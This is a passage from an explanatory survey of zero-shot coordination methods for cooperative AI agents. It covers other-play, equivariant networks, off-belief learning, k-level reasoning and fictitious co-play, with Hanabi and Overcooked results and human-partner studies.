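Hu and colleagues also tried three other plausible methods, which failed completely. One trained a population of agents. The other two came from behavioural economics and trained each agent to play with less sophisticated reasoners. One of these two, k-level reasoning, averaged no more than 1.5 points in cross-play over its first three levels. In hindsight, Hu and colleagues found the failures unsurprising, because none of the three methods would solve the lever game.

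### Twenty people from a board-game club

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, and was told nothing about either. The researchers varied the order so that practice with one agent would not favour the other. Because some decks are much harder than others, they used each deck twice, once with each agent and with a different person each time.

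| | Other-play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games in which the team lost all three lives | 45% | 85% |

The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three (p = 0.004). These averages count the cards played before a team lost its last life. Under the published rules, such teams score zero, so both averages would be lower.

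A difference of 6.6 points is large, and 20 games are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. But other-play may not account for all of it, because the self-play agent was a finished model from an earlier project, not the same program with relabelling turned off. Other differences in training may have contributed.

The self-play agent had also done well in cross-play, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seed, but it scored 9.15 with people. The other-play agent came from a group that averaged 22.07 in a harder test that also mixed network designs. The cross-play scores looked fairly similar, but the results with people were very different, which supports treating a high cross-play score as necessary but not sufficient for cooperating with people.

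Other-play may also make an agent's signals easier for people to read. Hu and colleagues describe a related agent, trained with other-play but without the auxiliary task. It tended to use colour hints to tell its partner to save a card, or to narrow down what a card could be before identifying it with a rank hint. Experienced players don't usually play like this, but Hu and colleagues found it easy to follow.

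People scored 15.75 points with the other-play agent, close to the average of about 15 for a hand-coded agent in the only earlier test with people that Hu and colleagues knew of. The hand-coded agent was built around human habits, while other-play used no knowledge of them. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website, though those players were a different kind of group. Dizdarević and colleagues later built models of human players to make such tests cheaper and easier to repeat.

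### When two runs choose different solutions

Treutlein and colleagues made the problem precise by defining a label-free coordination game. Each designer receives the same game under a random relabelling and trains a pair of agents on it. The designers then translate their agents back to the original labels, and an agent from one pair plays with an agent from another. They found a simple game in which other-play is not the best training method for this problem.

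The game has two levers and two rounds. Players score 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. They can only guess in the first round, for an average of 0. If they failed to match, they have to guess again. If they matched, they can coordinate in the second round, but there are two ways of doing so. Both can repeat the lever they just pulled, or both can switch to the other one. With either rule, a pair averages 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. When one player repeats and the other switches, they always miss after a match:

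| | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent repeats** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Agent switches** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

This is the corridor problem again, except that the agents must agree on a rule instead of a side. Relabelling the levers can't remove the problem, because it doesn't change what "repeat" and "switch" mean. In experiments, agents trained with other-play learned one rule about as often as the other, so agents from separate runs often clashed.

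Treutlein and colleagues fix this by adding a tie-breaker. A designer trains several other-play policies, uses a randomly initialised neural network to assign each a number, and keeps the policy with the highest. All designers share the same network. Before game records are fed into it, a program replaces their labels with neutral ones based on order of appearance, so the original names have no effect. When designers had up to 32 policies to choose from, agents from separate runs scored close to the theoretical maximum. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free game.

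They nevertheless rejected their own solution, because designers who share a random network have in effect agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. A natural preference, such as repeating what has just worked, would be easier to justify.

In some games, none of other-play's best policies is sensible, so a tie-breaker can't help. In another of their examples, the two players have slightly different jobs in a final round, which lets other-play tell them apart. When they fail to match in the first round, its best policies make one particular player switch levers while the other stays, but nothing indicates which player should switch. It would be more sensible for both to guess again, but other-play doesn't learn this because guessing again scores lower by other-play's own measure.

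Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the problem needs a new definition, in which designers may share general ideas but not seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. They also suspect that incompatible solutions, rather than poor optimisation, may explain the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play scores for the basic other-play agents in Hanabi.

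### Building the symmetry into the network

Poor optimisation was at least part of the explanation. Other-play trains an agent on many relabelled games so that it learns to treat them alike, but nothing guarantees that it will. In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) built this guarantee into the network. A network is equivariant if relabelling its input relabels its output in the same way. For example, if it hints red in some position, it must hint blue when red and blue are swapped.

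Their method can make any network equivariant. It shows the network the current position under several relabellings, translates each answer back to the original labels and averages the results:

S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) × the sum over all g in G of g⁻¹(ψ(g(x)))

Here ψ is the original network, x is its input and G is a set of relabellings. G has to be a group, meaning that combining or reversing its members always gives a member of G. Using all 120 colour orders would take a lot of computation, so the researchers tried groups of 5 and 10.

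Because the averaging needs no retraining, it also works on agents that are already trained. With the group of 10, it raised the cross-play score of the original other-play agents from 15.32 to 16.48 and cut the share of games in which they lost all their lives from 30.8% to 24.6%. Averaging has no effect on a network that is already equivariant, so this improvement shows that the agents had not fully learned the symmetry from other-play. Agents trained by independent Q-learning without relabelling gained more, from 10.53 to 13.62.

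A second set of agents used the group of 10 during and after training. They scored 16.08 and lost all their lives in 19.7% of games.

These gains close little of the gap, and the improved agents still scored nearly 8 points less with strangers than with themselves. An equivariant network can also follow either rule in the two-lever game, since both "repeat" and "switch" respect the symmetry. Averaging can even make play worse if an agent behaves very differently under each relabelling, because the average of many conflicting choices is close to random play.

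### Finding the symmetries

Other-play and equivariant networks both need a designer to supply the symmetries. This is easy for Hanabi's colours but much harder for a large environment with no obvious interchangeable parts. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) developed a way to learn symmetries from play.

They also loosened the definition of a symmetry. A strict symmetry must preserve every rule of the game, while an expected return symmetry only has to turn good self-play policies into equally good ones. Suppose two players can coordinate on an option that gives 1 point immediately or on one that gives 1 point a step later. Swapping these options changes the rules, so the swap isn't a strict symmetry. But both options give the same total, and separate training runs may well settle on different ones, so an agent should prepare for both.

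For Hanabi, each designer's program works as follows:

1. It trains six self-play policies.
2. It picks 64 random pairs of actions to swap.
3. For each swap, it trains a network to relabel the observations so that the six policies still score well.
4. It keeps the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score and uses them for other-play.

| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 24.04 | 4.02 |
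| Other-play with all 120 colour orders | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The score in the second row is much lower than the 15.32 reported by Hu and colleagues because the underlying learning algorithm is different. Within this table, eleven learned relabellings did far better than the complete list of true ones, which suggests that most of the clashes between these agents had little to do with colour.

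The method was less convincing in a kitchen from OvercookedV2. Cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from 162 to 28, so the agents became more consistent mainly by becoming bad at the task.

The two-round lever game also remains a problem. With three levers, the method recovers all six symmetries, and other-play then has one clear solution. Players who match repeat their choice, and players who miss both move to the lever that neither has pulled. If a match scores 1 and a miss scores 0, they average 1/3 in the first round and 1 in the second. With two levers, a miss leaves no unused lever, and no one-to-one relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch".

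A designer may not need a list of symmetries. As the previous section described, a large entropy bonus raised cross-play in two-player Hanabi to 24.45, higher than any of the other-play scores above. Forkel and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If the policy is a simple table of probabilities and training follows the exact gradient, a large enough bonus always leads to the same policy, whatever the starting point, and that policy respects every symmetry of the game.

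The proof does not guarantee a good policy. Forkel and colleagues built a small game in which a player can give up some reward to provide its partner with useful information. When the entropy bonus keeps the partner's choices fairly random, the partner often wastes the information, and the first player learns not to provide it. Other-play's objective still favours providing it, so supplied symmetries can help where the entropy bonus fails.

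### Labels that people share

Treating labels as arbitrary makes sense for designers who can't confer, but people share knowledge about what the labels refer to. Hu and colleagues mention the classic question of where to meet a friend in New York if you haven't arranged a place. People can often answer it because some places are better known than others. That knowledge is not in the rules of the game, and other-play excludes it by design. If a designer declares left and right interchangeable, the agent can't learn an arbitrary habit of favoring one side, but it also can't benefit if everyone in the building keeps right.

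Agents may be able to coordinate using a signal during the game in place of the labels that other-play makes unusable. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must independently pick the same card out of five. Other-play prevents rules such as "always pick green", so the players are left to guess and match only one time in five. The researchers let each agent see which objects its partner's network is attending to, and trained it to direct its own attention to the objects its partner will focus on. This gave higher cross-play scores than the competing methods in the card game, a foraging game and OvercookedV2. A human partner would have to provide the signal in some other way, perhaps through eye tracking.

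Language models don't coordinate reliably with each other, even though they can read labels. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. The team gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Since they haven't agreed what the light means, Alice's best choice is to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the team 5 points.

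Pairs of different models scored well below 5, even though they were told they would play with independent partners. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 read it as dog, and each model described its own reading as the natural one in its written reasoning. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up points to reveal the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. When all the models were given the same written principles for coordination, they consistently chose the safe option. These shared principles are similar to the training method that Hu's designers agree on in advance.

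Even where labels are arbitrary, relabelling removes only the private meanings that depend on them. One of the other-play agents in Hanabi used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule is the same under all 120 colour orders, so other-play does not discourage it. That agent was the worst partner for the group's best agent. A person who received such a hint would have no way to guess what it meant. Off-belief learning prevents these conventions by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions.

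## Off-belief learning: removing private meanings from actions

The rule "any colour hint means play your fifth card" survives relabelling because two habits support each other. Alice gives the hint only when Bob's fifth card is playable, because Bob will respond by playing it, and Bob plays it because Alice gives the hint only then. Self-play can produce such a pair of habits for any hint and any card.

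*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer, Cui and colleagues, 2021) prevents this by changing how Bob learns to interpret hints. Bob interprets every past action as if a fixed, simple policy had taken it. If that policy is random, Bob learns from a hint only what the rules guarantee, for example that these cards are red and the others are not.

### The same hint read in two ways

At the start of a game of Hanabi, the table is empty, so only 1s are playable. Alice gives Bob a hint that only his first card is red, so his second card must be one of the 40 cards in the other four colours. Twelve of those are 1s. If we ignore the cards Bob can see in Alice's hand, his second card is playable with probability 12/40 = 0.3.

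Suppose self-play has produced the rule that a red hint means "play your second card", an example that *Off-Belief Learning* also uses. Let *h₁* be the probability that Alice gives this hint when the second card is a 1, and *h₀* the probability that she gives it otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the card is playable after the hint is

0.3*h₁* / (0.3*h₁* + 0.7*h₀*)

| How Bob assumes Alice chose | *h₁* | *h₀* | Probability that the second card is playable |
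|---|---|---|---|
| By the private rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At random, from ten possible moves | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If a successful play counts as 1 and a lost life as −1, playing the second card is worth 1 under the private rule and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 under the random reading. Bob, trained with off-belief learning, therefore does not play the card, and Alice gains nothing by following the rule. Hinting "1" to point out the second card does help her, because it proves the card is playable no matter who gave the hint or why.

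A random partner's hints still reveal slightly more than their literal content. A legal hint must point to at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on Bob's hand. Fukushima and colleagues simulated such partners and found that plays failed only 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points less often than expected from the hints' literal content alone.

### The training procedure

Applied to two-player Hanabi, the method works as follows:

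1. The designer chooses a base policy π₀, usually one that picks at random among the legal moves.
2. The designer plays many games with π₀ and trains a second network, the belief model, to predict a player's own cards from that player's history.
3. The new policy π₁ plays games with a copy of itself.
4. At each turn, the program draws a hand for the acting player from the belief model. This creates a fictitious state, with cards the player would consider plausible if π₀ had made all the earlier moves.
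5. Starting from the fictitious state, the acting player makes a move and the partner replies, both using π₁.
6. The program uses the result to update the estimated value of the acting player's move. It then throws the fictitious state away and continues the real game with the real cards.

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Team Learning*, write the target for the update as

G′ₜ = r′ₜ + γr′ₜ₊₁ + γ² maxₐ Q(a | τ′ⁱₜ₊₂)

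and training changes the network to reduce ½(G′ₜ − Q(aₜ | τⁱₜ))². A prime marks anything that happens in the fictitious game.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q(a \| τⁱ) | the network's estimate of the total future reward if player i takes action a after history τⁱ |
| aₜ | the action whose value the program is updating |
| τⁱₜ | what player i has really done and observed by step t |
| r′ₜ | the reward for player i's move |
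| r′ₜ₊₁ | the reward for the partner's reply |
| τ′ⁱₜ₊₂ | player i's history when its next turn comes |
| maxₐ | the value of the best action at that turn |
| γ | the discount factor |

The hidden cards are inferred as if π₀ had chosen the earlier actions, but the partner's reply comes from π₁, the policy being trained. A partner playing at random would ignore Alice's hints, and she would learn not to give any. Because π₁ acts on the literal content of her hints, she learns to give useful ones.

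### Why separate runs reach the same policy

*Off-Belief Learning* proves that each base policy leads to exactly one new policy. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. No decisions follow the last move, so the value of each action there depends only on the rewards and the player's beliefs. Those beliefs depend on the base policy π₀ and the rules, which are the same in every run. The action values at the last move are therefore the same in every run, and so is the policy there. The same reasoning then applies to the move before it, and so on back to the first.

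Self-play has no such starting point, because the last player's beliefs depend on how their partner chose earlier moves, and the partner chose those moves based on how the last player would respond.

Two actions can still have equal values, and separate runs might then choose differently. To rule this out, the theory turns values into probabilities with a softmax:

π₁(a | τⁱ) = exp(Q(a | τⁱ)/β) / the sum over all legal actions b of exp(Q(b | τⁱ)/β)

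A small positive number β keeps the policy close to always choosing the best action, while equally good actions get equal probability.

The argument requires players to take turns. In the corridor, both people step at the same time, so each person's best step depends on the other's current choice, which neither can work out from beliefs about past actions.

### How this differs from off-policy learning

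Off-belief learning is different from off-policy learning, which means improving one policy with games that another policy played. The off-belief agents in Hanabi also learn off-policy, because their learning algorithm, a form of Q-learning, stores old games and reuses them after the policy has changed. The Simplified Action Decoder agents in the previous section, which averaged only 2.52 in cross-play, learned off-policy as well.

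Reusing stored games doesn't remove the conventions in them. If the partner in those games hinted red only when the second card was playable, playing that card after a red hint earned points, so an agent that learns from the games will pick up the private meaning. Cui and colleagues give this as the reason a designer can't simply train on another policy's games.

Actions in games between random players carry no private meanings, but a hint almost never helps in these games because the partner's later moves are random too. Off-belief learning avoids this problem by assuming that past moves were random and that future moves will be competent. No recorded game combines the two, so the method has to create fictitious states.

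### Adding inferences one level at a time

The policy trained on a random base policy is level 1. To train each higher level, the designer repeats the procedure with the level below as the base policy. An agent at any level interprets past actions as if the policy one level below had taken them.

Suppose the red 1 is on the table and Alice hints red, pointing only to Bob's newest card. Nine red cards remain and two of them are 2s, so from the hint's literal meaning alone, the chance that the card is playable is 2/9, or 0.22. But a level 1 partner hints selectively. If it gives this hint three times as often when the card is playable as when it is not, the chance rises to (3 × 2)/(3 × 2 + 7), or 0.46. A level 2 Bob is then more willing to play the card. A level 2 Alice learns to save red hints for playable cards, which makes the hint even more informative at level 3.

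Each level has only one possible outcome given the level below, so separate runs should add the same inferences in the same order. However, the designers must agree on which level to stop at.

Fukushima and colleagues measured the effect in the agents that the original project released, using 1,000 games per level. As with human pairs, they compared literal predictions with actual failures.

| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
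|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% |

Agents trained at higher levels play cards that look riskier than those level 1 agents play, but they fail less often. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) traces most of this to one rule, that a colour hint marks a playable card. At level 1, 18.1% of plays immediately follow a colour hint to the card, and they succeed about as often as the literal content of the hints predicts. At level 5, the share is 40.4%, and only 0.8% of those plays fail, although the literal content predicts that 41.1% would.

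They also tested how much level 5 depends on this rule. When they stopped both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents mostly played the card a turn later, so the hint had kept its meaning. Forbidding the agents from ever playing a card known only by its colour lowered the score by 5.77 points.

Level 1 also plays worse because it ignores its partner's intentions. When it played its newest card without any hint about that card, it failed 13.9 percentage points more often than literal content predicted, probably because a sensible partner would have pointed out a playable card. At level 5, such plays failed 23.5 points less often than predicted.

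### Scores at each level

Cui and colleagues trained off-belief agents to level 5 as a baseline for their own method, with five runs per level. The self-play scores below are calculated from the cross-play scores and percentage gaps they report.

| Level | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.59 | 21.50 |
| 2 | 23.86 | 23.75 |
| 3 | 24.20 | 24.10 |
| 4 | 24.25 | 24.03 |
| 5 | 24.30 | 23.99 |

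Even level 1, which relies on literal content alone, scores 21.5 and cooperates almost as well with strangers as with copies of itself. Level 2 adds more than 2 points. After level 3, self-play scores still improve slightly but cross-play scores fall, which Cui and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The proof guarantees one policy per level only when training finds the exact solution, which neural networks merely approximate.

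The original level 4 agents, whose levels were trained one after another, scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. With three players, they scored 23.38 in self-play and 23.02 in cross-play.

The researchers estimated how well the agents would play with people by pairing them with a clone of human play. Level 4 averaged 16.76 with the clone in the original experiments, and two later papers by overlapping teams reported 16.00 and 16.19. An other-play agent scored 8.55 in the same kind of test, so the improvement is large, but level 4 still scores about 8 points lower with the clone than with copies of itself.

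The clone's play accounts for much of that loss. In tests by Cui and colleagues, the level 4 off-belief agent and the clone lost all their lives in 6,144 games, but the agent caused only 663 of those losses. The clone may have misread the agent's hints or simply played badly.

Hu, Wu and Foerster report in *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans*, a post by the company that developed the agents, that human players liked them and many found them more intuitive to play with than earlier agents. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Dizdarević and colleagues later included off-belief learning in their benchmark of human-like partners.

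### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning also starts from a random policy, but it trains each level as a best response to the level below. The level 1 policy is therefore trained for a partner whose past and future moves are all random. It can learn to use hints, since even random hints are true, but it gains nothing by giving them. Off-belief learning teaches both skills at its first level.

K-level reasoning had failed badly in Hanabi when Hu and colleagues tried it for their other-play paper. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, made it work mainly by changing the training schedule. The usual schedule trains one level, freezes it and moves on to the next. Cui and colleagues instead trained five levels at the same time for 24 hours, regularly giving each level the latest version of the one below.

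With the usual schedule, level 5 scored 22.77 with the level 4 agent it had trained with but 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs, because it had adapted to the peculiarities of one frozen partner. The share of games in which the team lost all its lives rose from 0.4% to 19.8%. When all levels trained together, switching partners in the same way lowered the score only from 23.47 to 23.16, and the share of lost games stayed below 1%.

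Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing partner. Early in training, the partner's moves are almost random, so the agent at the level above encounters more situations and can learn less from the partner's choices. This pushes the agent towards literal content, as off-belief learning does, but without a guarantee.

They then trained one more agent as a best response to all the levels, mostly the top two.

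| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Best response to all k-levels | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.00 |

Off-belief learning scores higher in cross-play. With the clone, the ranking depends on which off-belief score is used, because the other method's 16.59 is above 16.00 but below the original 16.76. The evidence doesn't show that either method is better with people.

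The agents differ in how well they handle partners with unfamiliar habits. The level 4 off-belief agent scored 21.78 with a partner trained to favour colour hints but 14.46 with one that favours rank hints. This fits the finding that the agent's main convention concerns colour. The best-response agent scored about 17 with each partner.

### What the method costs

K-level reasoning needs only ordinary games, but off-belief learning also needs a belief model and a simulator that can replace the hidden cards mid-game and continue from there. This is easy for a card game but harder for driving, where the hidden facts include what other drivers intend to do.

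The belief model also has to work in games unlike those it learned from. Random players soon lose all their lives, so few of their games resemble the long, successful ones that level 1 plays. Cui and colleagues deliberately made this problem worse by giving teams two lives instead of three and removing the check that rejects impossible hands. The ordinary belief model then produced a possible hand on only about 83% of turns. To fix this, they also trained the model on positions from the new policy's games, while still having it predict what the base policy's actions would imply. This raised the figure above 99.5%, and level 1's cross-play score rose from 16.71 to 21.15.

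In the standard game, the researchers also trained both the policy and the belief model on games between neighbouring levels. Cross-play scores then kept improving up to level 5, where they reached 24.30 instead of 23.99.

Forkel and colleagues needed more than 240 hours per run on one graphics processor to train six levels of off-belief learning in two-player Hanabi. Plain self-play with a large entropy bonus took more than 40 hours per run, and its agents scored slightly higher in cross-play, at 24.45 against 24.30 for off-belief learning. The simpler method is the better choice if cross-play in Hanabi is the only goal.

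A large entropy bonus is not always a substitute for off-belief learning. In the previous section, it taught a player not to give up points to inform its partner, and it does the same in a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice or Bob can end play for 1 point. After a light signal, an off-belief Bob still considers both pets equally likely. A guess wins or loses 10 points, so it is worth 0 on average, and Bob ends play for 1 point instead. If showing the pet uses up 8 points, Bob's correct guess earns 10 and leaves the team with 2, so an off-belief Alice should show it.

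Adding levels to off-belief learning would not bring back a private code in this game. A level 1 agent gains nothing by using "on" more for one pet than the other, so a level 2 agent learns nothing about the pet from seeing "on".

The method also gives up conventions that people find useful. In situations that both people and off-belief agents encounter, Fukushima and Puphal found that level 2 plays much more like practised humans than level 1 does, and that level 5 is not significantly closer to them than level 2. But no level learns the finesse, in which a player hints about one card to get their partner to play another. When people played a card they had no hint about, just after a colour hint about a different card, the literal content of the hints predicted that 69.6% of these plays would fail, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 rarely makes such plays.

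Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a hierarchy built on a fixed base policy may be unable to express this kind of hint. That may be too strong, since the belief model covers the whole hand and could link a hint to any card in it. A likelier obstacle is that level 1 gains nothing by hinting at one card to get another played, so level 2 has no such hints to interpret. The human players had learned from a community that teaches the finesse, so casual players may mind its absence less.

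Cui and colleagues defend the choice of a random base policy as the one that assumes least about the partner, and it favours no colour or position. A designer could instead start from a policy cloned from people. The agent would then read hints as people use them, but training would require human data. Designers working separately would also have to agree on the base policy. It is unknown whether their agents would still match if each designer wrote their own code, because Wolski and colleagues tested that only for other-play.

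An off-belief agent normally practises only with itself, so a new partner can still lead it into situations it never met in training. Cui and colleagues tried to reduce this weakness by adding 3,200 games recorded from the human clone to level 4's training. The agent still interpreted past actions as the level below would have meant them, but it practised in positions the clone had reached. Its score with the clone rose from 16.19 to 16.64, and the number of lost games it caused fell from 663 to 473.

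## Training against a varied population of partners

Other-play and off-belief learning keep arbitrary habits out of an agent's play, but an agent that works with people still has to cope with theirs. A designer can prepare the agent by training it to work with a pool of artificial partners that have many different habits. If the pool is varied enough, the agent should learn to watch its partner and adjust.

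### Fictitious co-play

The best-known version of this approach is fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021. It has two stages:

1. **Build the pool.** The designer trains 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random seed, and saves each one three times: before training, when it reaches half its final score, and when it has finished. This gives 96 partners.
2. **Train the best response.** The designer freezes the partners, so that they stop learning. A new agent then plays many games, each with a partner drawn at random from the pool, and reinforcement learning updates only the new agent.

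The new agent's policy π maximises its average score over the pool:

(1/96) × the sum of J(π, p) over all 96 partners p

Because the partners are frozen, the agent has to adapt to them. If the partners kept learning, they would adapt to the agent too, and the pool could drift towards a single convention. Strouse and colleagues compared their method with population play, in which 32 agents learn together in random pairs. They explain that a shared reward encourages these agents to play alike, so the population ends up little more varied than a single self-play agent.

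Self-play agents trained from different random seeds learn different conventions. In the corridor game, about half would keep left and half would keep right. Suppose the new agent meets the same partner ten times in a row. If it always keeps left, it averages 5 points. If it guesses the first time and then copies the partner's side, it averages 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. Self-play never rewards watching the partner in this way, because the partner is a copy of the agent and always keeps to the expected side.

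The earlier versions add partners with different levels of skill. They require no extra training, since every self-play agent passes through these stages before it is finished. Strouse and colleagues measured their contribution by training agents with only the finished partners. They also tried varying the partners' network designs. The table shows deliveries per game, averaged over five Overcooked kitchens.

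| Test partner | Fictitious co-play | Without earlier versions | With varied networks | With varied networks, without earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier versions, the agent made fewer than half as many deliveries with the human proxy, although the pool still contained all 32 seeds. With an untrained partner it delivered almost nothing, even though one cook can do all the work alone in most of these kitchens. Its policy seems to have failed whenever the partner didn't do its share. Varying the networks recovered only part of the loss, and it did not help when the pool included the earlier versions.

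Carroll and colleagues left open whether their cloned partner helped because it resembled a person or because it was erratic. These results favour the second explanation. The untrained and half-trained partners are erratic but aren't modelled on anyone, and an agent that practised with them outscored the cloned-partner agent even with the human proxy, the type of partner the cloned-partner agent had trained for. This isn't a clean test, though, because the two methods also differ in the number of partners.

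### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred, and how strongly.

People made more deliveries with the fictitious co-play agent than with the self-play, population-play or cloned-partner agents (p < 0.001 for each), and no other agent did better in any kitchen. Leaving out the earlier versions lowered the score with people too. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others (p < 0.05).

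People clearly preferred the cloned-partner agent to the population-play agent (p = 0.003), even though they made about as many deliveries with each.

Two patterns in the recorded games may explain why fictitious co-play worked. Its agent spent 35% of its time moving, more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which probably means it got stuck behind people less often. One participant said that some partners seemed to know they had to move around a person, while others got stuck until the person moved. The fictitious co-play agent also used both cooking pots almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

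Fictitious co-play beat the cloned-partner method, but that method had little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of this data to train the practice clone. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 80 people in two difficult kitchens: Counter Circuit and a new variant called Multi-Strategy Counter, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. In the new kitchen, the cloned-partner agent beat fictitious co-play and two later population methods. However, Liang and colleagues built their fictitious co-play pool from only eight self-play agents, not 32. The ranking of the two methods therefore seems to depend on the kitchen, the size of the pool and the amount of human data.

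Strouse and colleagues list other limits. They tested only one game, and their method needs a known, fixed reward. If that reward doesn't match how people approach the task, the agent may be a poor partner. The designer also has to choose the pool by hand, which takes time and may build in the designer's assumptions. A pool of 32 self-play agents was enough for these kitchens, but a more complex game might need an unrealistically large one.

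### How many partners are enough

A simple count shows why the size of the pool is a concern. Suppose a task involves k independent conventions, each with two options that work equally well if both partners choose the same one. In a kitchen, these might be which way to walk around the counter and which pot to fill first. There are then 2ᵏ possible combinations of habits. If each seed settles on each option with equal probability, 32 seeds cover the following share of them:

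| Two-way conventions | Combinations | Average share covered by 32 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 99% |
| 5 | 32 | 64% |
| 6 | 64 | 40% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.003% |

Six conventions with two options each allow 64 combinations, so 32 partners could cover at most half of them. Saving earlier versions of those partners probably doesn't help much, because they come from the same 32 training runs.

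However, the agent may not need to meet every combination. With six conventions and 32 partners, each option appears in about 16 partners, so an agent that learned to recognise each convention separately could handle a new combination of familiar options. The number of combinations is a serious obstacle only if the conventions affect one another, or if training doesn't teach the agent to respond to each one separately.

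Training can fail in this way. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) used a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four letters. Bob sees the letter and guesses the number, winning 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. Either player can also opt out for 0 points. Bob learns the true number after each round, so he could work out Alice's code as they play. There are 24 codes that give each number its own letter.

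Ni and colleagues trained a single agent, Bob, as the best response to partner pools of different sizes. With a small pool, Bob adapted about as well as an agent built to identify its partner. As the pool grew, Bob increasingly used one fixed policy that worked reasonably well with every partner. Bob still had the information needed to adapt, but a fixed policy is easier to learn, and training stopped improving once it reached one.

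The effect was milder in Overcooked. When Ni and colleagues increased the pool from 5 partners to 75 in the Counter Circuit layout, the single best response kept improving with new artificial partners, but it improved less than an agent that explicitly identified its partner's strategy.

### Making the pool more varied

Since random seeds may produce many similar partners, researchers have looked for ways to get more variety from a pool of the same size. The main methods differ in what they change:

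| Method | Source of variety | Recordings of people |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | Random seeds and stages of training | No |
| Trajectory diversity | A reward for playing differently from the rest of the pool | No |
| Maximum-entropy population | A reward for spreading the pool's actions widely | No |
| Adversarial diversity | A reward for scoring badly with the rest of the pool | No |
| Biased rewards | Extra points or penalties for particular actions | No |
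| GAMMA | A model that generates new partners | Optional |
| GOAT | A search for generated partners that the agent handles badly | No |

A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in a game. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) recount that Lupu and colleagues proposed trajectory diversity in 2021, and that agents trained with their pools beat self-play agents when paired with new partners in Hanabi. The method has a weakness because, as Liang and colleagues note, different patterns of behaviour don't necessarily reflect different strategies. For example, two cooks can take different steps while following the same plan.

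Maximum-entropy training adds a bonus for the entropy of the pool's average policy. Suppose one partner always goes left and another always goes right. Their average policy is an even split, which has the highest possible entropy. But two partners that each choose at random have the same average, so the bonus is the same for a pool of varied specialists as for a pool of erratic partners. The partners also train for a high score, which limits how erratic they become.

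Adversarial diversity directly trains partners to follow incompatible conventions. Each partner learns to score highly with a copy of itself and badly with the other partners in the pool. In the corridor game, this would push one partner to keep left and another to keep right.

Partners rewarded for diversity may learn sabotage instead. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens. A partner can open with an unusual move that acts as a secret handshake, then cooperate if the other player gives the expected reply and deliberately ruin the game otherwise. This behaviour gets a top score for diversity, but an agent that practises with such a partner learns little about cooperation.

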